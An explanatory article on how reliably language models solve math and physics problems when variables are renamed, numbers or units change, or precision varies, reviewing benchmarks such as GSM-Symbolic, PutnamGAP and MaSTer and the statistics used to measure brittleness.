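# Robustness of language models to changed symbols, numbers and numerical precision in technical problems

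## What does it mean for an answer to be robust to symbols, numbers and precision?

People now use large language models, which are programs that produce text, to solve problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. A model's answer is robust if the model still answers correctly when the problem changes slightly. If someone renames a variable, a robust model gives the same answer under the new name. If someone changes a length from 2.00 m to 2.37 m, it calculates the new result correctly. But models may solve a problem and then fail a version that a person would barely regard as different. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) treats this as a distinct type of failure, in which performance looks adequate but is unstable. Researchers call the small, controlled change a perturbation, the original problem the seed problem, and each changed version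 a variant.

Robustness matters because people at work rarely pose a problem in a textbook's wording. An engineer may call a pendulum's length h, measure it at 2.37 m and have it on file in centimetres. Models are usually judged by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers, but each problem is tested with only one wording and one set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. The gap can be wide in technical mathematics. In *ASyMOB*, Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2025) expanded 100 seed problems of a kind that engineers and scientists often meet, such as integrals and differential equations, into a set of 35,368. The average success rate fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the whole set, though the strongest models' scores fell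 much less.

### How a model answers and how a benchmark marks it

Before a language model processes text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks called tokens and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits; Anthropic puts the average for its Claude models at roughly 3.5 English characters. The tokenizer tends to keep common strings whole and split rare ones. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025), the name "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four. The model therefore receives L and pendulum_length as different lists of numbers, even when they stand for the same quantity in a formula.

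The output is also a list of token IDs, as Anthropic's user lesson *Tokens* explains. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Always picking the token with the highest score is called greedy decoding, and many robustness experiments use it to keep chance out of the results. Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that training on next-token prediction rewards text that is plausible from one token to the next, while mathematics needs a derivation that holds from start to finish.

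Models do better on problems with several steps if they write the steps out first. This working, called a "chain of thought", becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what follows, so it serves as scratch paper. Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The final answer can still differ from the result of the working. Amjad and colleagues show a solution to a word problem about two sisters planting flowers in which the working correctly arrives at 10 flowers and divides by two to get 5 each, but the final line gives 6.

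Most benchmarks mark only that final line. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, took the number after the phrase "The final answer is" or, if there was none, the last number in the response. The prompt in *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tells the model to put its answer after four hash signs. Formulas need more care, since 2π√(L/g) and √(4π²L/g) are equal. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, first tidied the notation and then checked whether two expressions were equal using SymPy, a program that manipulates formulas by fixed rules. Decimals need a tolerance, which limits how far the number may be from the reference answer. The flower solution fails under all of these schemes, while a response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning passes.

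### One pendulum, seven changes

For small swings, a pendulum of length L takes a time T = 2π√(L/g) to swing out and back, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With L = 2.00 m and g = 9.81 m/s², the square root is 0.45152 s, and multiplying by 2π gives 2.84 s to three significant figures. The following should happen when someone alters the problem.

| Change | New version | Correct response |
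|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable | L becomes q, still 2.00 m | Same number, 2.84 s; a formula in the answer takes the new name, T = 2π√(q/g) |
| Change a number | L = 2.37 m | Recompute: 3.09 s |
| Change the unit | L = 200 cm | Same: 2.84 s |
| Leave a letter in place of the number | L unspecified, in metres | Recompute as a formula: T = 2π√(L/9.81), or about 2.01√L seconds |
| Use an equivalent form | Multiply the right-hand side by sin²x + cos²x | Same: 2.84 s |
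| Ask for fewer digits | Two significant figures | Same quantity, rounded: 2.8 s |
| Ask for more digits | Five significant figures | Same quantity, recomputed more finely: 2.8370 s |

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Zhai and Wan, 2025) expresses the general idea in notation. Let x be the seed problem, y its answer and τ the change. The model receives τ(x), and the marker compares its response with y_τ, the answer that the change ought to produce. For some changes y_τ is the same as y, but for others someone has to work it out afresh, and a mistake there would make a sound model look brittle. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) follows the same logic, pairing each of its seven families of change with the behaviour of a stable model. For instance, adding inessential text to a problem should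 not change the answer.

A surface rename changes only the names of variables and parameters, so the algebra stays the same. The new name can be a neutral letter like q, but Hao and colleagues use four other kinds. For the pendulum's length, these might be a descriptive word such as "stringlength", an unrelated noun such as "violin", a misleading term such as "mass", and a garbled string.

A numeric variant changes a problem's answer but keeps the method for solving it. Researchers often generate these variants from a template, which is a problem with slots for names and numbers, plus conditions that keep the result sensible. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) commonly required quantities to divide evenly, so that the answer to a school problem would not include a fraction of a person. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) includes both numeric variants and ones that only rename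 variables. Of its 100 altered competition problems, 63 have new variable names only and 37 have new constants as well.

Writing a number differently falls somewhere between these. *Fragile Reasoning* includes edits as slight as changing "60%" to "60 percent", which require no calculation. After the switch to 200 cm, a solver has to convert the length back to metres, and one who puts 200 straight into the formula gets 28.4 s, ten times too long.

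Leaving L as a letter changes the problem more than renaming it does, because the answer becomes a formula that covers every length. Setting L = 2.00 recovers 2.84 s. Shalyt and colleagues point out that a model that can handle the lettered version can in principle handle any numerical one by substituting at the end, but they report that models often did worse with the numbers than with the letters. The factor sin²x + cos²x always equals 1, so an equivalent-form variant that includes it has the same answer as its seed but requires more reading and simplification.

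### Two meanings of precision

The last two rows of the table concern precision in the everyday sense, the number of digits in a problem and its answer. Asking for five figures looks trivial but exposes rounding along the way. Suppose the working rounds the square root to 0.452. The result is then 2.8400 s, which is right to three figures and wrong to five. (A physicist would object to the request anyway. A length known only to the nearest centimetre could be anything from 1.995 to 2.005 m, which puts the period between 2.833 and 2.841 s. The five-figure version tests calculation, with 2.00 taken as exact.)

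In its second meaning, precision refers to the floating-point format, such as FP32 or BF16, that the computer uses to store numbers when it runs a model. Each format has a fixed number of bits, so the computer has to round, and rounding slightly shifts the scores of candidate tokens. If two candidates are nearly tied, a shift can put the other one first, and the model then continues its working from a different token. A user could therefore submit the identical pendulum problem twice and get a right answer in one format and a wrong answer in another. The answer should stay the same when only the format changes. The two meanings are connected in one respect, as Song and colleagues list limited numerical precision among the suggested causes of models' arithmetic mistakes.

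### Harmless changes and harder ones

A model's failure on a variant is evidence of brittleness only if the variant is no harder than the original problem. Much of the dispute in this field is about whether the variants are harder.

Shalyt and colleagues use an integral to show which changes they accept as perturbations. The standard way to integrate x²eˣ is integration by parts. Adding a parameter to the exponent gives x²e^(Fx), which the same method can integrate after a simple substitution, so they accept this change. Adding the parameter to the power of x instead gives x^(2B)eˣ, whose integral involves the incomplete gamma function, which many students never meet. They reject this change, although the two edits look equally small.

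Huang and colleagues asked annotators to make two minimal edits to each of 279 competition problems, a "simple" one that the original method still solves and a "hard" one that it does not. In one original problem, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard version puts the three in order and requires the first to sit beside the second and the second beside the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Part of that fall is due to the hard variants being more difficult, but when the researchers read 20 of the model's errors, they attributed about 40% to memorisation, such as reusing the old method without checking that it still applied. The pendulum problem also becomes a hard variant if the pendulum is released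 from 60° instead of a few degrees, because the true period is then about 7% longer than the formula gives.

Changes to numbers are the most contested. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids them on the grounds that new numbers alter the problem's mathematical constraints. That seems too strict for the pendulum problem, where changing 2.00 to 2.37 leaves the steps the same. The objection is stronger when the new numbers are also larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues intended to keep their numbers close to the original range, but Długosz and colleagues found that the integers in the variants were systematically larger. When they retested 20 of the models, they found a statistically significant change in only 8, and number size accounted for the change in 4 of those.

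Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted a clause that seemed relevant but was meant not to affect the answer, and the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with new clauses because the originals were never released. A second model, used to check the clauses, classified only 117 of 945 as truly irrelevant. Many of the others, such as a remark that the goods cost €12 last month, might reasonably be used in the calculation. With the clauses that passed, none of the three models tested showed a drop in accuracy distinguishable from zero. The same was true when a different model did the check and three times as many clauses passed.

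Failures on equivalent forms are harder to classify. The answer cannot change, and Shalyt and colleagues confirmed that the models could simplify each inserted expression on its own, so a failure must come from the longer, more tangled whole. People also make more mistakes on tangled expressions, so whether to call this brittleness or ordinary difficulty is partly a matter of definition. This is a good reason to keep the kinds of change separate. Hao and colleagues object to single robustness scores because a drop in a mixed score could come from unfamiliar names, harder problems or the presence of test problems in the training data (contamination), and the score alone does not show which.

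### From SVAMP to the tests of 2026

*Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) helped establish this style of testing with SVAMP, a set of 1,000 primary-school word problems written as variations on 100 seed problems. For example, a problem might say that Jack has 8 pens, Mary has 5, and Jack gives Mary 3, then ask how many Jack has now. One variation asks about Mary instead, another reverses the gift, and a third presents the same information in a different order. The best system at the time, a small network built for word problems, scored 43.8% on SVAMP, against 82% and 89% on two older sets. It also answered 64% and 78% of those older problems correctly with the question deleted, so it was relying on surface patterns. General-purpose language models later replaced such systems, and GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school problems,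 became a standard test. In October 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and reported declines across 25 models. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

In 2025, *MATH-Perturb*, *Putnam-AXIOM* and *ASyMOB* extended the method to competition and university mathematics. Hao and colleagues did so too, with 5,255 variants of 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. The school-level results of 2026 are mixed. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 *GSM-Symbolic* problems and found that accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points when the model reasoned in ordinary language. A month later, *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization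 with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) reported that accuracy on original questions can still overstate how stable a model's arithmetic is when the numbers change.

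## How is brittleness measured?

To measure brittleness, researchers first need problem variants with answers they can trust. People can write templates, programs can rewrite formulas, and language models can rewrite whole problems as long as something other than the model checks the result.

### Making variants and keeping their answers right

A template for the pendulum problem would have a slot for the length and the formula 2π√(L/g) to calculate the answer. *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024) describes an early version of this method for competition mathematics, in which each problem becomes code that produces new questions with their answers. One wrong formula in a template makes the answer key wrong for every variant. Each slot also needs suitable limits. A slot for the release angle would have to exclude wide swings,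 where the formula is inaccurate, or a model that calculated the true period would be marked wrong.

Using programs to rewrite formulas takes less manual work. Shalyt and colleagues added between two and five letters to each seed problem by hand and worked out the new answer. For example, a limit equal to e^(1/4) became one with the letters A, B and C, equal to A·e^(C/4). A program then removed letters in every combination, so a version with four letters also gave four versions with three, six with two and four with one. It also replaced letters with numbers. Setting A = 17 and C = 57, for instance, changes the answer to 17e^(57/4). Because the program makes the same substitution in the question and the answer, the new answer is correct as long as the handmade version was.

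Renaming symbols is simpler still, but a new name may already be in use. If a program renames the pendulum's L as g, √(L/g) becomes √(g/g), and the problem no longer makes sense. Hao and colleagues had a language model propose new names and a program reject any that the problem already used.

A language model can rewrite a problem much more freely, but it can also change the meaning by accident. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Samira Golsefid checked most rewrites in two ways. One check tested whether the new text logically implied the old, and in the other a second model judged whether the content and answer were preserved. Golsefid also measured how much of the text had changed, because a model told to edit heavily may edit only lightly.

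For rewrites that change the answer, Hao and colleagues required five judges to approve a variant unanimously, twice in a row. They calculate that a flawed variant has less than a one in ten billion chance of passing, but this assumes the judges make mistakes independently. All five were the same model, OpenAI's o3, so they would tend to miss the same things. An audit of a tenth of the accepted variants found no substantive errors, which is better evidence that the variants are sound.

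### Searching for variants that a model fails

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaSTer (Math Stress Tester), a system that searches for rewrites of a problem that make a model fail. Its rewriter, its verifier and the target model under test are all language models. The search starts from a problem that the target has solved. The rewriter writes a new version, the target answers it, and the verifier decides whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the answer is wrong. If both are true, the search stops and the problem counts as failed. If not, the rewriter receives the verdict and tries again. Five of these conversations run in parallel for up to three rounds each, so a problem can be rewritten up to 15 times.

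In one seed problem, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price, so the total is $64. The rewriter added a vase for $10 and said to ignore its cost. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B calculated $64 but then added the cost of the vase. A small model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 assumed each glass cost 60% as much as the one before it and got about $12.50.

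On GSM8K, MaSTer made models fail between 47% (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) and 94% (LLaMA-3.2-1B) of the problems they had originally solved. Larger models failed less often, but the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition still fell from 87% to 67% with GPT-5 as rewriter and verifier. The verifier's reports of failure seem reliable, since human annotators agreed with 117 of 120.

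These are worst-case figures, so they can't be compared with an average drop on a fixed set of variants. A model fails a problem if it gets even one of 15 rewrites wrong, and searching through more rewrites finds more failures. When Hou and colleagues allowed 50 rewrites instead of 15, the failure rate of LLaMA-3-8B rose from 64% to 88%. The rewrites are also tailored to the model being tested. The DeepSeek model failed on only 18% of the rewrites that LLaMA-3.2-1B got wrong.

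### Five scores from one table

Researchers can summarise the same results on a fixed set of variants in several ways. Here are invented results for two models on five seed problems, each with two variants.

| Seed problem | A: original | A: variant 1 | A: variant 2 | B: original | B: variant 1 | B: variant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
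| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 5 | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

Each model attempts ten pairs of problems, each pair consisting of an original and a variant. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model solves only the original, g the number in which it solves only the variant, and s the number in which it solves both. Model A has b = 3, g = 0 and s = 7. Model B has b = 3, g = 2 and s = 3.

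| Score | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Accuracy on originals minus accuracy on variants | 100% − 70% = 30 points | 60% − 50% = 10 points |
| Resilience | Accuracy on variants divided by accuracy on originals | 70/100 = 70% | 50/60 = 83% |
| Flip rate | (b + g) divided by all pairs | 3/10 = 30% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Capability-loss rate | b/(b + s) | 3/10 = 30% | 3/6 = 50% |
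| Solved in every variant | Share of seed problems with all variants right | 3/5 = 60% | 1/5 = 20% |

Model B is more robust than Model A by accuracy drop and resilience, but less robust by every other measure. This is because Model B's two gains cancel two of its three losses, while Model A solved every original problem and so could not make any gains.

Hao and colleagues use the capability-loss rate because weak models have little accuracy to lose. A model that solves 5% of the originals cannot drop by more than 5 points, even if it fails every variant.

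Papers also define a flip differently. *Fragile Reasoning* counts only changes from right to wrong, which would give both models three flips. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another.

The share of problems solved in every variant is called "effective accuracy" in *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate problems, and "worst-case accuracy" in *DynaMath* (2024), which has ten variants for each of 501 seed problems. This score depends on how the failures are spread across problems. If Model A's three failures were on three different problems instead of two, its share would be 40% instead of 60%, while its other scores would stay the same.

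Golsefid adds two scores for changes that are graded by severity. "Stability" is accuracy with each answer weighted by how much of the text changed. The "collapse point" is the mildest level of change at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's baseline. For a model with a baseline of 90%, that threshold is 72%.

Gains and losses cancel in real experiments too. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models statements about the order of people in a line, then reworded some of them, for instance from "Amy is in front of Bob" to "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the originals and 72.0% on the reworded versions, but 278 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 314 changed from wrong to right. Together, these changes affected about a third of all pairs.

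Model rankings can also hide the effect. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that perturbation made AI coding agents less successful in 13 of 16 combinations of model, software and benchmark but barely changed how the models ranked.

### The repeat-run baseline

Models usually pick their tokens with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. If a researcher keeps only the problems that a model solved and runs them again, accuracy can therefore fall even though the problems are unchanged. Suppose a model always solves half the problems in a set and solves each of the others 60% of the time. On average, it solves 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% of the set on the first run and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6² = 68% on both runs. Its accuracy on the selected problems falls from 100% to 68/80 = 85%.

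This happens because the selection favours problems that the model solved by luck. Across the whole set, accuracy on the second run is still 80%, because the model also solves some problems that it failed the first time. In general, if p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, the expected capability-loss rate between two identical runs is the average of p(1 − p) divided by the average of p. The rate is zero only if p is 0 or 1 for every problem.

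A score conditioned on earlier success therefore needs a repeat run of the unchanged problems as a baseline. If variants of the problems in this example produced a capability-loss rate of 25%, only 10 percentage points would be due to the changes. The flip rate needs the same baseline, which here would be 24% because 12% of problems flip in each direction. The share of problems solved in every variant also needs a baseline, since this model would solve ten out of ten unchanged copies only about 50% of the time. The accuracy drop and resilience do not have this bias if they cover the whole set, although they still vary from run to run.

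MaSTer is especially exposed to chance failures, since it starts from solved problems and gives the target up to 15 chances to fail. Hou and colleagues checked this by sampling answers to the unchanged problems as many times as MaSTer had tried. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model failed 39% of problems through repetition alone, against 62% with rewriting. For LLaMA-3.2-1B the figures were 68% and 94%. Rewriting raises the failure rate, but a large part of that rate appears without it. The comparison is not exact, because the control used a temperature of 0.6 (a setting for how random the choice of tokens is), while the MaSTer runs used zero, or greedy decoding. When the researchers ran each variant that had caused a failure five more times, the DeepSeek model solved them 54% of the time, so the search had mostly found problems on which the model was unreliable rather than ones it could not solve.

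The same caution applies to the results of Hao and colleagues, who ran a single pass. They found a median capability-loss rate of 40% for renamed problems and 70% for the deeper rewrites, and some of each figure may be due to chance. The gap between the two is harder to explain by chance, because both rates are measured against the same original run.

Greedy decoding makes repeat runs agree without removing the model's underlying uncertainty. A model that is nearly undecided between a right and a wrong step will take the same one every time, but almost any edit to the problem might make it take the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between problems.

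Another useful baseline is an edit that should make no difference. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, so there was no evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender. Similarly, to test whether misleading variable names harm a model, researchers should compare them with neutral new names as well as the original ones. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that the particular edit, such as replacing spaces with tabs, had only a minor effect on performance.

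Researchers can also test the analysis itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds must be a false alarm.

### Paired tests and related variants

Because every variant has a seed problem, researchers can compare results problem by problem rather than by average. Jiang and Zhai use McNemar's test for this, as do Hao and colleagues. The test uses only the pairs whose result changed, and checks whether the numbers of losses (b) and gains (g) differ by more than chance would explain. In its simplest form, a value of (b − g)²/(b + g) above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-5-mini's 278 losses and 314 gains, the value is 36²/592, or about 2.2, so the two-point difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Because the test measures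 only net change, it cannot show that the model's answers were stable, and here a third of them were not.

Pairing makes small effects easier to detect because it removes differences in difficulty between problems. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two models that each solve about half of a set of 164 coding problems. Their scores must differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that in paired comparisons the randomness of the answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, which is a good reason to collect several answers to each problem. The same reasoning applies when comparing one model's results on two versions of a problem.

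Variants of one template are not independent, so adding more of them reduces the chance error in measured accuracy less than adding the same number of independent questions would. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates with 50 variants each, or 5,000 questions. If all the questions were independent, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(0.8 × 0.2/5000), or about 0.6 percentage points. But the 50 variants of a template share a story and a solution method. If a model solved either all the variants of a template or none, the 5,000 questions would give only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 4 points.

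Real data fall somewhere in between. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlation among results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, and accounts for clustering by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

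Długosz and colleagues applied both ideas to GSM-Symbolic. They fitted a statistical model in which the odds of a right answer depend on the template's difficulty and on whether the question is an original or a variant. They then refitted it 2,000 times, each time drawing whole templates at random, to see how much the estimated effect of being a variant changed. With this method, they found significant changes in only 8 of 20 language models. Even that count may be too high, because it treats each model separately. Among 20 models with no real change, one would pass the 5% threshold by luck on average.

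### Separating numbers from wording

Several things in a problem may change at once, so a flip alone doesn't show which one changed the answer. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to separate the effect of the operands (the numbers in the calculation) from that of the wording.

Stolfo and colleagues distinguish two effects of changing the numbers in a problem. In one example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, which makes 25. If the numbers become 10 and 15, the total is still 25, so any change in the model's answer is a "direct effect" of the operands, which a good solver would not show. If they become 12 and 20, the total is 32 and the answer should change to match. The "total effect" is the model's response to number changes that can alter the result. They treated wording similarly, replacing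 the story with one that needed either the same operation or a different one. In their terms, a robust model has small direct effects and a sensitive model has large total effects. Both matter, because a model that answered 25 to every problem would be perfectly robust but not sensitive.

The researchers generated 500 pairs of problems for each template and tested 13 GPT models, from small versions of GPT-2 to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Robustness did not rise steadily with size. Among the models without instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), the larger ones shifted more probability towards the new correct result when the numbers changed. But their top answer changed almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed.

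The large GPT-3 "Davinci" models did far better on both counts. They were also instruction-tuned, so the improvement may not be due to size. But instruction tuning alone did little for Alpaca, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 7B. The gap between its total and direct effects was 9.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the untuned model.

Even Davinci-003, the best model tested, became unstable when problems had three numbers instead of two. Its answer changed 87% of the time when the numbers changed but the correct answer stayed the same, compared with 17% on two-number problems. The measure counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a change, so the 87% partly reflects problems the model could not solve.

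## What happens when variables are renamed or familiar symbols redefined?

Language models cope much better when variables are renamed than when familiar symbols are redefined. Renaming is about the mildest change to a mathematical problem. Redefining a familiar symbol looks just as small on the page, but the solver has to set aside its learned meaning.

The largest test of renaming is PutnamGAP, a set of variants that Hao and colleagues built from Putnam contest problems from 1938 to 2024. Of the 1,051 original problems, 803 require a proof and 248 a calculation. Each has four renamed versions and one "kernel" rewrite, which changes the setting and the answer but should keep the plan of the proof. The researchers ran 18 models once on every version, and a language model graded the results against reference solutions.

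### One formula under four sets of names

In a problem from 1938, the solver has to find the shape of a buoy that gives the greatest volume for a given surface area. The buoy is made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height. If the cylinder has radius r and height h, its volume is πr²h. Each cone adds a third of that, so V = (5/3)πr²h. The table shows this formula after each kind of renaming, with the results for the whole set.

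| Names | The formula becomes | Average fall in accuracy | Capability-loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | volume = (5/3)π · radius² · altitude | 0.8 points | 30.0% |
| Unrelated | calendar = (5/3)π · monument² · daybreak | 2.7 points | 33.6% |
| Misleading | surfacearea = (5/3)π · perimeterlength² · depthvalue | 2.9 points | 35.7% |
| Garbled | mnbvcxza = (5/3)π · qzxwvtnp² · yrklsfhd | 3.2 points | 35.7% |
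| Kernel rewrite | (a different buoy) | 10.0 points | 57.3% |

The last column pools the solved problems from all 18 models. Its rates are lower than the medians of 40% and 70% given earlier because strong models solve more problems and so have more weight in the pooled rates.

Renaming variables lowered accuracy only slightly. The largest drop for any model was 5.6 points, when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78.4% to 72.8% under misleading names, and o3 did slightly better with descriptive names than with the original letters. Misleading names lowered accuracy no more than garbled ones, so there is little sign that the false hint in a word like "surfacearea" misled models. Kernel rewrites lowered accuracy much more, by 12.9 points for o3, 14.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.6 for Grok 4.

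### Losses, gains and chance

The capability-loss rate can exceed 30% while accuracy falls about 3 points, because newly solved problems offset most of the losses. Out of 1,000 problems, the average model solved about 283. With garbled names, it failed about 101 of those but solved about 69 others, for a total of 251.

Hao and colleagues include descriptive names, such as "radius" for a radius, as a sanity check, since they should do no harm. Of the 283 problems the average model solved with the original names, it failed about 85 with descriptive names, but it also solved about 77 that it had failed before. Models are roughly this inconsistent on Putnam problems anyway. Compared with descriptive names, garbled names account for only about 16 extra losses per 1,000 problems.

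The published repeat runs do not provide a baseline that would settle the matter. Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on a sample of originals and kernel rewrites, but not on the renamed problems. They report the accuracy of each run, but not the share of problems that flipped between correct and incorrect across runs.

The statement of the buoy problem contains no variable names, since r and h appear only in the solution, so the question is identical under all four renames. If a model solves it under one set of names and fails it under another, the difference can only come from chance in the solving or the grading. The problem therefore provides a small baseline for chance variation. Any other problem of this kind would add chance differences in the same way and pull the measured effect of renaming towards zero.

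Renaming variables still has a real effect. Hao and colleagues also renamed the variables in ALG514, a set of 514 algebra word problems that one model could nearly always solve. Garbled names lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 89.3%. The model failed 35 problems it had solved before and solved 13 it had failed, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It lost only about 7% of the problems it could solve, compared with 36% on the Putnam set. This gap would be expected if most of the changed results on Putnam involve problems that a model can solve only some of the time. Weak models can lose more accuracy. On 159 harder problems from the MATH competition set, garbled names lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by 21.4 percentage points.

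Renaming variables may also lower newer models' scores. On a sample of 100 Putnam problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 3.5 points with descriptive names, 4.7 with unrelated ones, 8.1 with misleading ones and 11.8 with garbled ones. Only the drop with garbled names was statistically significant, and it was measured on 85 problems.

### What goes wrong in a failed solution

To test whether renames and kernel rewrites break solutions in different ways, Hao and colleagues replaced the variable names in each pair of solutions with common placeholders, then counted how many distinct tokens a model's solution to a renamed problem shared with its own correct solution to the original. Failed solutions shared fewer tokens than successful ones in all 72 combinations of model and rename, by an average of 0.75 standard deviations. The gap shrank to 0.23 when they used the expert solution as the reference. They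 conclude that a model that fails a renamed problem has drifted from its own earlier approach, which they call self-inconsistency.

But correct solutions will usually resemble each other more than they resemble a wrong one, whatever caused the error. Failures on a second run of the unchanged problem might show the same gap. The measure also does little to separate renames from kernel rewrites. A kernel rewrite needs different mathematics, so the model's earlier solution can't serve as a reference. Only the expert solution works for both, and against it the gaps are 0.23 for renames and 0.35 for kernel rewrites.

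Some failed responses were too short to compare, so the researchers excluded them. On problems with misleading names, 63% of Claude Opus 4's failed responses were under 200 characters or less than a quarter as long as the model's original solution. For most models, the share was below 10%.

In a second experiment, Hao and colleagues retested four models on problems that each had solved in the original form but failed as a variant. They did this in up to three ways: with no help, with the opening of the model's own correct solution translated into the new names, and with the opening of an expert solution. They cut each opening off at its first equation and removed anything that gave away the answer.

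| Variant | Solved with no help | Solved with own opening | Solved with expert opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7% | 31.4% | 44.1% |
| Unrelated | 22.8% | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| Misleading | 24.8% | 30.1% | 37.6% |
| Garbled | 23.6% | 22.7% | 35.3% |
| Kernel rewrite | 15.8% | – | 23.3% |

The first column is the closest the study comes to a repeat run of the renamed problems. Asking again turned about a quarter of the failures into successes, so many of the failures were due to chance.

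The expert opening rescued more failures. Across the renamed problems, it succeeded 90 times where the attempt without help failed, and failed 28 times where the attempt without help succeeded. For kernel rewrites the counts were 15 and 6, a difference that is not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues infer that an expert opening repairs rename failures but has limited effect on kernel failures. That contrast is too sharp for these counts. When the two attempts differed, the expert opening did better 76% of the time for renames and 71% of the time for kernel rewrites, and the kernel test was much smaller. Success rates rose by about 7 points for kernel rewrites, compared with 12 to 19 for renames, so a difference may exist, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

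The expert's opening recovered 162 of 409 cases, while the models' own opening recovered 123, even though it was slightly longer on average. If models failed because they lost track of the new names, their own opening, already written in those names, should have helped as much as the expert's. When the researchers read 12 of the pairs, they found that the expert openings typically stated the form of the answer or committed to a method. The better mathematics in these openings explains why they helped more. GPT-4o-mini was an exception and did better with its own opening. A small trial gives some evidence that names matter too. A short instruction to rename the variables back to clear symbols raised o3's score on 100 garbled problems from 48% to 58%, though a change of that size could be chance.

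### Are kernel rewrites simply harder?

Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness left in strong models is that they can't carry a plan of proof into a new setting. This holds only if the new setting is no harder than the old one, and most people would call the kernel rewrite of the buoy problem harder than the original. In the rewrite, the cylinder has a single cone of half its height, and its flat base counts towards the surface area. The plan is still to write down area and volume, eliminate one variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and find the best ratio of h to r. But in the original, squaring the area equation to remove a square root makes the h² terms cancel, which leaves a simple formula for h and a best ratio of (2/5)√5. In the rewrite the terms don't cancel, and the answer, about 1.552, is the root of a cubic equation.

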